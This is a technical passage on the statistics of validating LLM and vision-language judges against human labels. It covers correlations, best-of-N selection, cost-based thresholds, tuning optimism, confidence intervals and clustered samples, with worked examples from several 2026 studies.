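Judge and human scores often correlate more strongly for whole systems than for individual outputs, because a system's score averages over many outputs. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored descriptions of scientific figures from 0 to 100. Three annotators scored 120 descriptions, written by four models about 30 figures. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the annotators' scores was 0.58 over the 120 descriptions and 0.80 over the four models' averages.

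The 0.80 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways. With no ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.80 over four means that one pair of neighbours has swapped places:

1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.80

Three orders have one such swap and one is perfect, so a random ranking would do this well 4 times in 24, or 17% of the time. Even a perfect ranking of four systems has a 4% chance of being luck. The odds change quickly as the number of systems grows:

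| Systems | Correlation with one neighbouring pair swapped | Chance that a random order does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.02% |

The correlation of 0.58 over 120 descriptions is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is well below the 0.87 between two annotators on the 39 descriptions they both scored. Using Mistral Large 3 as the judge raised the 0.58 to 0.65.

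GPT-4o's scores were also 15.0 points below people's on average, and the gap varied by model. It was 9.4 points for Gemma 3 27B and 25.6 for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's advantage over Gemma was about 16 points smaller in GPT-4o's scores than in people's. Oamen and colleagues write that such offsets don't alter the ranking of the models, but a correlation of 0.80 means that GPT-4o's ranking differed from people's.

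People can't score a description above 100, so the judge's average for GPT-5.2 was at most 74.4 on these 30 figures, compared with 91.6 on all 250. The 30 figures may have been unusually hard for the judge to score, or the scoring may have changed between the two evaluations. Either would make the validation a poor guide to the published scores.

A rank correlation counts every swap of adjacent systems equally, although swapping two nearly equal systems matters less. On MDMR-Bench, the same three image generators came top whether Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-5.4 was the judge, but the next three, which were within 1.3 points of each other under Gemini, changed order. Zheng and colleagues repeated the generation and judging three times on one group of tasks, and Seedream 4.0 beat Seedream 5.0 in two runs and lost in the third. These checks compare judges and runs with each other rather than with human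 labels, but they show that gaps of about a point are too small to support a ranking.

### Choosing among outputs for one prompt

A judge may also have to pick the best of several outputs for the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies this with text answers, but the statistics are the same for images. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score stored with each answer, which Landesberg doesn't describe as a fresh human rating.

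The pooled correlation between the judge's and the reference's scores, across all answers, was 0.47. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Landesberg calculated it by subtracting each prompt's average from its four scores, separately for the judge and the reference, and correlating what was left.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. The pooled correlation can therefore be split into a part from the prompts' averages, which have a correlation of about 0.53, and a part from the differences between answers:

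√(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47

Only 0.06 of the 0.47 pooled correlation comes from distinguishing between a prompt's answers. Giving every answer the judge's average score for its prompt would have raised the correlation slightly, to about 0.48, but the scores would have been useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg measures the usefulness of a judge's choices by how much of the possible gain over random choice they capture. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice averages 0.74 and perfect choice gives 0.90, so a judge whose choices averaged 0.82 would capture half the gain. Landesberg found that GPT-5 captured 21% of the gain and picked the best answer 32% of the time.

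Ties were part of the problem, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking which answer was better raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%, but some of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers separately.

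Easy comparisons also inflate the pooled correlation. It rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
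| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is a rough guide, because the same analysis estimates that a 25% gain requires a correlation of 0.17, yet GPT-5 captured only 21% with a correlation of 0.27.

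Pooling different types of task can inflate a correlation, just as it can inflate AUROC. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, LLaVA-Critic's correlation is 0.40 over all the answers but averages 0.32 when calculated separately for each of the 14 task types.

### Which correlation to report

The data points in the correlation should match the decision that the judge will make.

| Use | Correlation to report | What else to report |
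|---|---|---|
| Sorting a mixed pool, for example to choose what people review | Over single items in the pool | The correlation within each task type |
| Choosing among outputs for one prompt | Within prompts | Ties and the share of the possible gain captured |
| Comparing outputs by checklist score | Over outputs' averaged scores | Agreement on single answers, if anyone will use them |
| Ranking systems | Over systems' average scores | The number of systems and the gaps between them |
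| Reporting a grade as a number | No correlation is enough | Average error at each human grade, and interval widths |

The judge's intended use also determines which items people need to label. With only one output from each of 400 prompts, a within-prompt correlation can't be calculated. Four outputs from each of 100 prompts require the same number of labels and give 600 within-prompt comparisons, although these are less informative than 600 independent ones. To check a ranking of systems, it is better to label some outputs from every system than many outputs from a few systems.

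## Choosing the threshold

Correlations and AUROC can be used to evaluate a judge's scores without a threshold, but a pipeline needs one to decide which robot videos to keep. Many projects default to 0.5. That threshold gives the fewest wrong verdicts only if the scores are calibrated. Even then, it is the best choice only if keeping a bad video is as harmful as discarding a good one.

### What the costs imply

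Call it a false accept when the judge passes an item that people would fail, and a false reject when it fails one that they would pass. Let *A* be the cost of a false accept and *R* the cost of a false reject. If an item is positive with probability *p*, passing it costs (1 − *p*) × *A* on average and failing it costs *p* × *R*. Passing is cheaper when

p > A / (A + R)

If a false accept and a missed success do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5. If one failed attempt in a training set does as much harm as losing three good ones, the threshold is 0.75. If a missed success does five times as much harm as a false accept, it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

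The formula needs the probability that holds in the pool the judge will grade. Take an invented judge with these results:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

Between the thresholds 0.7 and 0.9, sensitivity falls by 0.24 and specificity rises by 0.08, so 24% of positives and 8% of negatives have scores in that range. On a balanced validation set, 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.08) = 75% of the items in the range are positive, and the score looks well calibrated. In a pool with 10% positives the share is

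(0.10 × 0.24) / (0.10 × 0.24 + 0.90 × 0.08) = 25%

| Score | Share positive at a 50% base rate | Share positive at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 and above | 96% | 72% |

In the 10% pool, if a false accept and a missed success are equally bad, only items scored 0.9 or above are worth passing. If a missed success is five times as bad as a false accept, items scored from 0.7 to 0.9 are also worth passing, because 25% of them are positive and only 17% need to be. If a false accept is three times as bad as a missed success, rejecting everything is better than using any of the four thresholds, because even the top group is only 72% positive, short of the required 75%.

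A researcher can recalibrate the scores on labelled items from the pool and then apply the formula. It is often simpler to compute the average cost per item at each threshold and take the lowest:

cost = A × (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) + R × base rate × (1 − sensitivity)

### Rules that don't ask for costs

People often can't put a price on an error, so they choose the threshold that does best on some summary measure. For the invented judge in the 10% pool, the measures are:

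| Threshold | Youden's index | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 6% |

Youden's index, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is the factor by which a judge shrinks true differences between systems. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so a balanced sample is enough to maximise it. Maximising it gives the same threshold as minimising weighted error when *R*/*A* equals (1 − base rate) / base rate, so in the 10% pool it weights a missed success nine times as heavily as a false accept. The index is the same here at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, but few people would consider them equally good, because for every 100 items in that pool, the lower threshold finds 1.4 more successes and lets through 12.6 more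 failures.

The best-accuracy rule is the cost rule with false accepts and false rejects weighted equally. When few items are acceptable, it favours strict thresholds and can reject every item.

F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the judge's positives and the human positives. Lowering the threshold to include another group of items adds twice the group's human positives to the numerator and the group's size to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if the share of human positives in the group is more than half the current F1. At a threshold of 0.9, half of F1 is 0.28 and the next group is 25% positive, so including that group would lower F1.

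A precision floor sets the threshold to the lowest value at which at least a stated share of the judge's positives are correct. This makes sense when people will use the accepted items without checking them. The floor does not limit how many good items the judge rejects.

The last rule sets the threshold so that the judge's pass rate equals the human pass rate, which makes false accepts and false rejects equal in number. In the 10% pool, this threshold would be roughly 0.82, between two of the listed thresholds. The match holds only at that base rate, so the judge's pass rate would still be biased for a system with a different success rate. A later section covers correcting a pass rate after the threshold is fixed.

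| Rule | Choice at a 10% base rate | Choice at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Best accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Best F1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Precision of at least 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pass rate closest to the human one | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lowest cost if a missed success costs five false accepts | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A threshold chosen on a balanced validation set needs to be recalculated for the pool's base rate, unless it was chosen using Youden's index.

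### Thresholds used in practice

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a video generator and uses a judge's verdict on each generated video as the reward. False accepts are especially harmful here because training then reinforces movements that only look successful. With Robometer as the judge, the paper requires a success probability of at least 0.85. With Qwen3-VL, it requires four successes out of five verdicts.

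Suppose the judge labels a certain failed attempt a success 60% of the time. A simple majority of five would pass that attempt 68% of the time, while the four-in-five rule would pass it 34% of the time. For a real success that the judge labels correctly 90% of the time, the four-in-five rule lowers the chance of passing from 99% to 92%.

Neither rule guarantees a particular precision. Wang and colleagues also ran both judges on about 10,000 real attempts from each of four groups of tasks. In the group with new objects, 94% of Robometer's success verdicts were correct, and it detected 95% of the successes. In the group with new goals, those figures were 28% and 9%. Qwen3-VL's precision was 91% in the group with new objects and 61% in the group with new goals.

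Shi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75 to keep half-finished work out of their training data, and 4,923 trajectories passed it. Their score rates how well the agent did, so the formula that derives a threshold from the relative harm of each error doesn't apply. If the score were a probability, 0.75 would imply that keeping a bad trajectory is three times as harmful as losing a good one. The support for 0.75 comes from their human audit.

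Wang and colleagues also trained a small success classifier on 10 demonstrations for each group of tasks and set its threshold to 0.9 by checking it on those same demonstrations. Almost no generated videos passed, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5. Training policies with this reward still lowered their average success from 43% to 32%. They attribute this to the classifier overfitting its few examples, which no threshold could fix. The original 0.9 was misleading because the classifier had already been trained on the demonstrations used to choose it.

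### The optimism of tuning and testing on the same labels

Choosing a zero-shot judge's threshold on the same labels used to measure its accuracy inflates the reported accuracy, even though the judge wasn't trained on those labels. The size of the effect is easiest to see with scores that contain no information.

Suppose the scores are random and the set has *n* positives and *n* negatives. Go down the list from the highest score, adding 1 for each positive and subtracting 1 for each negative. If everything down to some point in the list passes, then

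accuracy = 1/2 + running total / (2n)

The best threshold is where the running total is highest. Every order of the positives and negatives is equally likely, and a counting argument known as the reflection principle gives the probability that the highest total is at least *k*. It is C(2n, n − k) / C(2n, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Summing this over *k* from 1 to *n* gives the average:

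average highest total = ½ × (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1)

For 20 positives and 20 negatives, this is 3.49, so the average apparent accuracy is 0.5 + 3.49/40, or about 59%. It is 56% for 50 of each and 53% for 200 of each. On new labels, the accuracy would be 50% in every case.

Individual results can be much further off. With 20 examples of each class, a useless score looks at least 65% accurate about one time in six. If a researcher tries ten independent useless scores, each at its own best threshold, and reports the best result, the apparent accuracy averages 67%. Trying ten prompts has a similar but weaker effect, because different prompts to the same model tend to produce the same mistakes. The overestimate is also usually smaller for a score that separates the classes well, because fewer thresholds are then close to the best.

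Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in their own results in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*. They studied small language models solving maths problems, not judges. Their score predicts when a model should answer once and when it should draw five answers and take a vote. They chose the threshold that saved the most computation while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting. For four versions of such models, each tested on the same 400 problems, the chosen thresholds kept 98.1% to 98.8%. Because the rule picks thresholds that just clear 98%, it would produce figures slightly above 98% even if the true ones were lower. The lower ends of the intervals around these figures range from 76% to 86%.

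Yang and colleagues used cross-validation only to train the model that produces the scores. They then chose the threshold on the pooled scores and reported results on those same scores. They acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic, by an amount they can't measure without a separate dataset.

### Ways to avoid it

The remedy that needs the fewest labels is to fix the threshold before seeing any of them, either at 0.5 or at the value implied by the relative severity of false positives and false negatives. Every label can then be used for testing. If the judge's scores are badly calibrated, the fixed threshold may be a poor one, but the test will at least reveal that.

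With more labels, a researcher can choose the threshold on the items used to tune the prompt and report results on the reserved items. If the researcher then adjusts the threshold because the results are disappointing, the reserved items become tuning data too.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small set. With 100 labelled items in five groups of 20:

1. Set one group aside and choose the threshold on the other 80 items.
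2. Apply that threshold to the 20 items and record the verdicts.
3. Repeat for the other four groups, which gives 100 verdicts on items that had no part in choosing their own threshold.
4. Compute the accuracy from those 100 verdicts, and choose the final threshold on all 100 items.

The accuracy measures the procedure for choosing a threshold rather than the final threshold. If the five thresholds differ widely, the set is too small to choose one reliably.

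The researcher has to make every choice inside step 1, including which prompt to use. If a model has to be trained to produce or recalibrate the scores, the researcher also has to run an inner round of cross-validation on the 80 items. The inner round supplies scores for choosing the threshold, and the outer round tests the result. This is nested cross-validation, which the study by Yang and colleagues did not use.

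### How many labels a threshold needs

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a threshold chosen on a small sample fails to meet its target. The items were text, and the reference labels came from benchmarks. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict with a probability for each possible label. If the probability of its verdict reaches the threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the item goes to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much.

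They wanted the most lenient threshold that would lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything. For each labelled item they recorded −1 if the combined system was wrong where GPT-6 was right, +1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. One rule requires the average of these numbers to be at least −0.02. The other requires it of a lower confidence bound:

average − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

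They drew labelled samples 2,000 times from 1,850 pairs of answers, chose a threshold on each sample, and scored it on the remaining pairs.

| Rule | Labels | Draws that lost more than two points | Median share sent to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 48 | 40% | 6% |
| Average | 96 | 44% | 6% |
| Average | 384 | 50% | 5% |
| Lower bound | 48 | 7% | 32% |
| Lower bound | 96 | 5% | 32% |
| Lower bound | 384 | 3% | 13% |
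| Lower bound, one threshold per benchmark | 96 | 0.6% | 20% |

Adding more labels doesn't fix the first rule. If a lenient threshold's true loss is close to two points, its measured loss will fall within the limit about half the time, however large the sample. Using the lower bound requires a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate, so the share sent to GPT-6 falls from 32% to 13%.

Separate thresholds help because the pool mixes two benchmarks. JEV is about as accurate as GPT-6 on RewardBench, which supplies 81% of the pairs, but far less accurate on JudgeBench. A single threshold that is safe on average therefore lets through too many errors on JudgeBench. This also happened outside the simulation, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge. The first rule gave a threshold of 0.7 based on 96 pairs, and the combined system lost 4.8 points on 270 new JudgeBench pairs.

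Li and colleagues chose thresholds for two new sets of tasks, using 100 labels for each, and ran the system on 570 further pairs. On the first set's labels, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which the average rule allows. The lower bound was −4.3 points, so the stricter rule required 0.95, where there was no loss. For the second set it required 0.99. With these stricter thresholds, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy on both sets while sending it 74% of the pairs and saving a quarter of the cost. The average rule allowed 0.9 for both sets. At that threshold, the system would have sent 60% of the pairs to GPT-6 and lost 0.5 points overall, so the stricter rule wasn't needed this time.

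This example exposes a weakness in the lower bound. If the sample contains no gains or losses, the standard deviation is zero and the bound equals the average, as if the result were certain. But a system that loses 3% of items would show no losses in about one in 20 samples of 100 items. Ruling out a loss rate of 2% with 95% confidence takes 149 items without a loss.

### Two thresholds with abstention between them

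The stronger judge in such a system can be a person. With a graded confidence, the judge passes items above an upper threshold, fails those below a lower one and leaves the rest for review. If a review costs *c* and always gives the right answer, passing an item is cheaper than reviewing it when (1 − *p*) × *A* < *c*, and failing it is cheaper when *p* × *R* < *c*. The two thresholds are therefore

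upper = 1 − c/A

lower = c/R

If avoiding an error of either kind is worth ten reviews, the upper and lower thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1. If it is worth only two reviews, both thresholds are 0.5 and nothing is worth reviewing.

Suppose the invented judge, in the 10% pool, passes items scored 0.9 or above, fails those below 0.3, and leaves the remaining 39% for people to review. Wrong verdicts drop from 7.2% of all items, with the single threshold of 0.9, to 2.6%. Of the judge's automatic verdicts, 4% are wrong, but the error rate is 28% for passes and only 1% for fails.

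A judge can also abstain on only one kind of verdict. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge of computer-using agents first looks at the last five frames of a run and then explores the evidence further. Keeping only the "fail" verdicts that the exploration confirmed raised their precision from 88% to 92% on the WebArena benchmark, and from 84% to 93% on OSReward, which has human labels. But it also discarded 51% of the fail verdicts on WebArena and 71% on OSReward, and by the published counts at least 80% of the discarded verdicts were correct.

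### What a risk guarantee assumes

Some methods choose the threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a target with high probability. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for text-only judges of factual answers. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted verdicts in a labelled set and the errors among them. It then computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate, the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing that few errors or fewer. It chooses the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this bound within the target.

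Under this bound, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% means that the judge can make no more than 4 errors on 100 accepted labelled items. Even if the judge makes no errors, the threshold must accept at least 29 labelled items.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled and future items are drawn independently from the same source, so it doesn't cover a new robot or a new type of task. It also assumes that the reference labels are correct. In the main experiments by Badshah and colleagues, those labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. Finally, the guarantee limits the average error rate over all accepted verdicts, so the invented judge would meet a 5% target even though 28% of its automatic passes are wrong.

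A judge can meet the target by accepting very few verdicts. The system of Badshah and colleagues searches the web and judges again when the judge's confidence is too low. It applies a second threshold to the new verdict and abstains if confidence is still too low. With Qwen3-14B judging answers from Qwen3-8B and a target of 20%, the search raised the share of accepted verdicts from 14% to 81% on one set of questions. With a target of 5%, the system accepted almost no verdicts on that set.

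Over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate was at or below the target in every configuration. However, the guarantee is about how often a threshold chosen from a single labelled set gives an error rate above the target, and an average can't show how often this happened.

### Choosing among many thresholds

The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues search over pairs of thresholds, and with 1,000 labelled items there can be a million pairs. Some pairs will have few errors by luck, and the search is more likely to select them. The Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee by dividing the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. Badshah and colleagues report results with this correction as a conservative alternative. For a million pairs and a target error rate of 10%, the smallest error-free sample that can meet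 the target rises from 29 items to 160.

A researcher can test several thresholds without correcting for multiple tests by fixing a short list in advance and testing from the strictest to the most lenient. The researcher stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the target and uses the one before it. This procedure selects a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The strictest threshold must accept enough items to have a chance of passing.

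Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study the opposite task, in which an auditor wants to refute a vendor's claim that some setting of a system meets a standard. The auditor has to show that every permitted setting fails. The best-looking setting is again flattered by luck, by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of groups of items that the settings can treat separately, divided by the number of labels. If a setting may accept up to *K* separate ranges of scores, must keep at least a share *κ* of the items, and misses the error target by *γ*, the number of labels needed grows roughly as

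K × (1 − κ) / (κ × γ²)

Being free to choose the threshold requires fewer extra labels when the system must keep nearly all items. In simulations with four ranges, keeping at least 50% of items required 4.4 times as many extra labels as keeping at least 90%.

They also tested six confidence rules on the three vision-language judges from the study by Kumar and colleagues, counting a grade as an error if it was more than one point from the human grade. For every judge, they found error targets that all six rules miss, but these failures are hard to prove because a mixture of populations, in each of which at least one rule meets the target, would produce the same overall data. These targets covered a range of about 5 to 6 percentage points where a single annotator had supplied the labels. They also tested one of the judges on captions graded by several annotators, and the range shrank to 0.3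 points. Noise in the human labels may therefore account for much of the difficulty, although the captions were also an easier task.

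## How much a small validation set can show

A judge that matches the human labels on 46 of 50 items has a measured agreement of 92%. Another 50 items from the same pool might give 86% or 96%. Small validation sets are common because human labels are expensive, so readers need to know how far the measured agreement could be from the judge's agreement rate on the whole pool.

### An interval for a rate

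The Wilson interval gives a range for a share *p* measured on *n* items:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 46 of 50, this is (0.958 ± 0.084) / 1.077, or 0.81 to 0.97.

| Items on which judge and people agreed | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 78 of 100 | 78% | 69% to 85% |
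| 368 of 400 | 92% | 89% to 94% |

If researchers drew many random samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the pool's true rate. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many labels. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it can miss the true rate if the human labels are wrong or the pool changes.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when *p* is near 100%. If the judge gets 10 of 10 items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the judge could still be wrong on other items. When every verdict is right, the lower end of the Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is 72% for 10 items and 89% for 30.

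In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested interval methods on simulated and real evaluation scores, mostly with 15 to 100 items. For yes-or-no data, the Wilson interval was among the best and contained the true rate about as often as it should. For ratings and other bounded scores, Arawjo recommends a t-interval computed on the log-odds scale.

The study also warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the labelled items with replacement and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. For differences between two systems scored on the same yes-or-no items, no version reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap had adequate coverage on ratings and continuous scores, but its intervals were wider than necessary. In the extreme case where the judge is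 right on all ten items, every resample is also ten out of ten, so the ordinary bootstrap gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

### The rarer class sets the precision

Sensitivity and specificity are each estimated from only one class of items. The OSCAR judge's sensitivity of 0.66 was measured on 50 successes, so its interval runs from 0.52 to 0.78. At the lower end, the judge would miss nearly half of all successes. Its specificity of 0.90, measured on 50 failures, has an interval from 0.79 to 0.96.

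Even a large audit can leave an error rate uncertain. In the 960-label audit by Shi and colleagues, 25 of the 480 rejected trajectories were good, so the true share of good trajectories among those the judge rejects could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 7.6%. For the hypothetical weak agent whose trajectories the judge accepts only 10% of the time, that uncertainty alone means the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.76.

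Kappa has an approximate standard error of

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n) / (1 − chance agreement)

The standard error of the OSCAR judge's kappa is 0.041 / 0.50 = 0.083, so its kappa of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.72. On the usual verbal scale, that range runs from the bottom of "moderate" well into "substantial".

### The 50 answers in *Reading Scene States*

In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether vision-language models had given harmful assistance in response to images. To validate this judge, they had three people label 50 answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge matched the majority label on 92% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.78. It rated 72% of the answers harmful, compared with 80% by majority label.

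These figures are enough to reconstruct the table. The people labelled 40 answers harmful and the judge labelled 36, so the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms by four. The judge and the people disagreed on only four answers, so all four were misses.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| People: not harmful | 0 | 10 | 10 |
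| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

Kappa calculated from this table is 0.78, which matches the published value. Sensitivity is 0.90, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.96. Specificity is 1, but it was calculated from only ten answers, so its interval runs from 0.72 to 1. If the true specificity were 0.72, the judge would label 28% of a completely harmless model's answers as harmful. The interval for kappa is also wide, from about 0.58 to 0.99.

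All four of the judge's errors were misses, but this is weak evidence that it is strict about what it calls harmful. Of the 50 answers, 40 were harmful, so if the errors had fallen on answers at random, all four would have been misses about 40% of the time.

Wu and colleagues note that pairs of annotators agreed on 90% to 94% of the answers, about as often as the judge agreed with the majority. Those rates imply that the three annotators disagreed with the majority on one, two and three of the 50 answers, while the judge disagreed on four. The annotators had an advantage because their own votes counted towards the majority, and the judge disagreed on just one more answer than the annotator who disagreed most. All 50 answers came from one model, InternVL3.5-8B, but the judge later scored eight models, so a confidence interval computed from these answers does not cover the judge's agreement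 with humans on the other seven.

A roughly even split of errors can be just as uninformative. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) compared a text-only judge with people on 45 chatbot replies, each graded pass, partial or fail. The judge and the people gave the same grade to 29 replies. Of the 16 disagreements, 11 went in one direction and 5 in the other. The paper describes this split as balanced and reports no systematic bias. But the 95% confidence interval for the larger share is 44% to 86%, so the judge could be unbiased, or it could err in one direction about six times as often as in the other.

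### Correlations and AUROC

Correlations can't exceed 1, so their intervals are lopsided. The standard method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, works on a transformed scale:

1. Convert the correlation *r* to ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).
2. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. For a Pearson correlation the standard error is 1/√(n − 3). For Spearman, a common approximation is √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)).
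3. Convert both ends back, using (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1).

*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of image pairs that illustrate opposite answers to survey questions. Its automated judge averages two models' scores for how well each pair illustrates the answers. On 36 examples, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.614 with the average rating from four people. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.80. This is converted back from an interval of 0.343 to 1.087 on the Fisher-transformed scale, where the estimate is 0.715 with a standard error of 0.190.

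Wang and colleagues call the judge's agreement with people comparable to the agreement between people, which had a correlation of 0.583. The sample is compatible with that, but also with a judge that is much worse or much better. A Spearman correlation of 0.60 would have an interval from 0.44 to 0.72 with 100 examples, and from 0.53 to 0.66 with 400. The formulas for these intervals are least reliable when many values are tied, as they are with yes-or-no labels.

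For AUROC, Hanley and McNeil's approximation needs only the value *A* and the numbers of positives (*n₁*) and negatives (*n₀*):

standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Here *Q₁* = A/(2 − A) and *Q₂* = 2A²/(1 + A). An AUROC of 0.90 on 50 positives and 50 negatives has a standard error of 0.032. If only 10 of the 100 items are positive, the standard error is 0.066, and the 95% interval 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.066 extends above 1. Computing the interval on the log-odds scale avoids this, and gives 0.68 to 0.97 with 10 positives and 0.82 to 0.95 with 50.

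Chen and colleagues tested robot judges on 150 successes and 129 failures, a much larger set than most such tests use, but the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B (0.939) and Robometer-4B (0.930) is still smaller than the standard error of either score, about 0.015. Both models scored the same videos, so comparing them video by video could be more precise, but we can't tell from the two published scores alone which model is better.

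### Items that share a scene or a prompt

These formulas all assume that each item gives independent evidence. Twenty videos of the same kitchen aren't independent, because a reflection on the counter that causes the judge to make an error in one video will probably do so in the others.

The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of items per group, and the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how much more alike the judge's errors are within a group than across groups. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. The design effect depends on whether the judge's errors cluster, not on whether the robot's successes do.

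Suppose 400 videos show 20 scenes, with 20 videos of each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 6.7, so the 400 labels give about as much information as 60 independent ones. For an agreement of 92%, the interval is 82% to 97%, which is hardly narrower than with 50 unrelated videos. With 400 independent labels, it would be 89% to 94%. Spreading the 400 labels over 100 scenes, with four videos each, would make them equivalent to about 210 independent labels.

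Scores within a group can be so similar that each extra one adds little information. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took ten real coding sessions and simulated nine continuations of each. A text-only judge scored how realistic the 90 continuations looked, and 92% of the variation in its scores lay between sessions. If *ρ* is 0.92, the 90 scores carry about as much information as 11 independent scores. Lim and Neo therefore averaged the nine scores for each session and calculated their interval from the ten averages. This method also works for judge-human agreement and doesn't require an estimate of *ρ*, but it needs a reasonable number of groups.

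Several ratings of the same item form a group as well. Harfi and colleagues collected 258 ratings on only 60 replies. Kappa between the judge and single ratings was 0.50, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.60. On the 45 replies with at least three ratings, kappa between the judge and the majority was 0.59, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.79. The second interval is wider because it is based on only 45 labels. Harfi and colleagues bootstrapped both intervals by resampling whole replies, which accounts for the grouping. Arawjo's simulations didn't cover kappa, but they give some reason to suspect that the interval from 45 replies is still too narrow.

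### Picking the best of several judges

Suppose five judges each agree with people 85% of the time and make independent errors. If all five are tested on the same 50 items, the highest score will average about 91%, so reporting it as that judge's accuracy overstates the accuracy by about 6 points on average. The highest score averages about 87% with 400 items and 86% with 2,400. The effect is smaller when the judges make similar mistakes. Measuring the chosen judge again on fresh items corrects the overstatement, as it does for a threshold tuned on the test labels.

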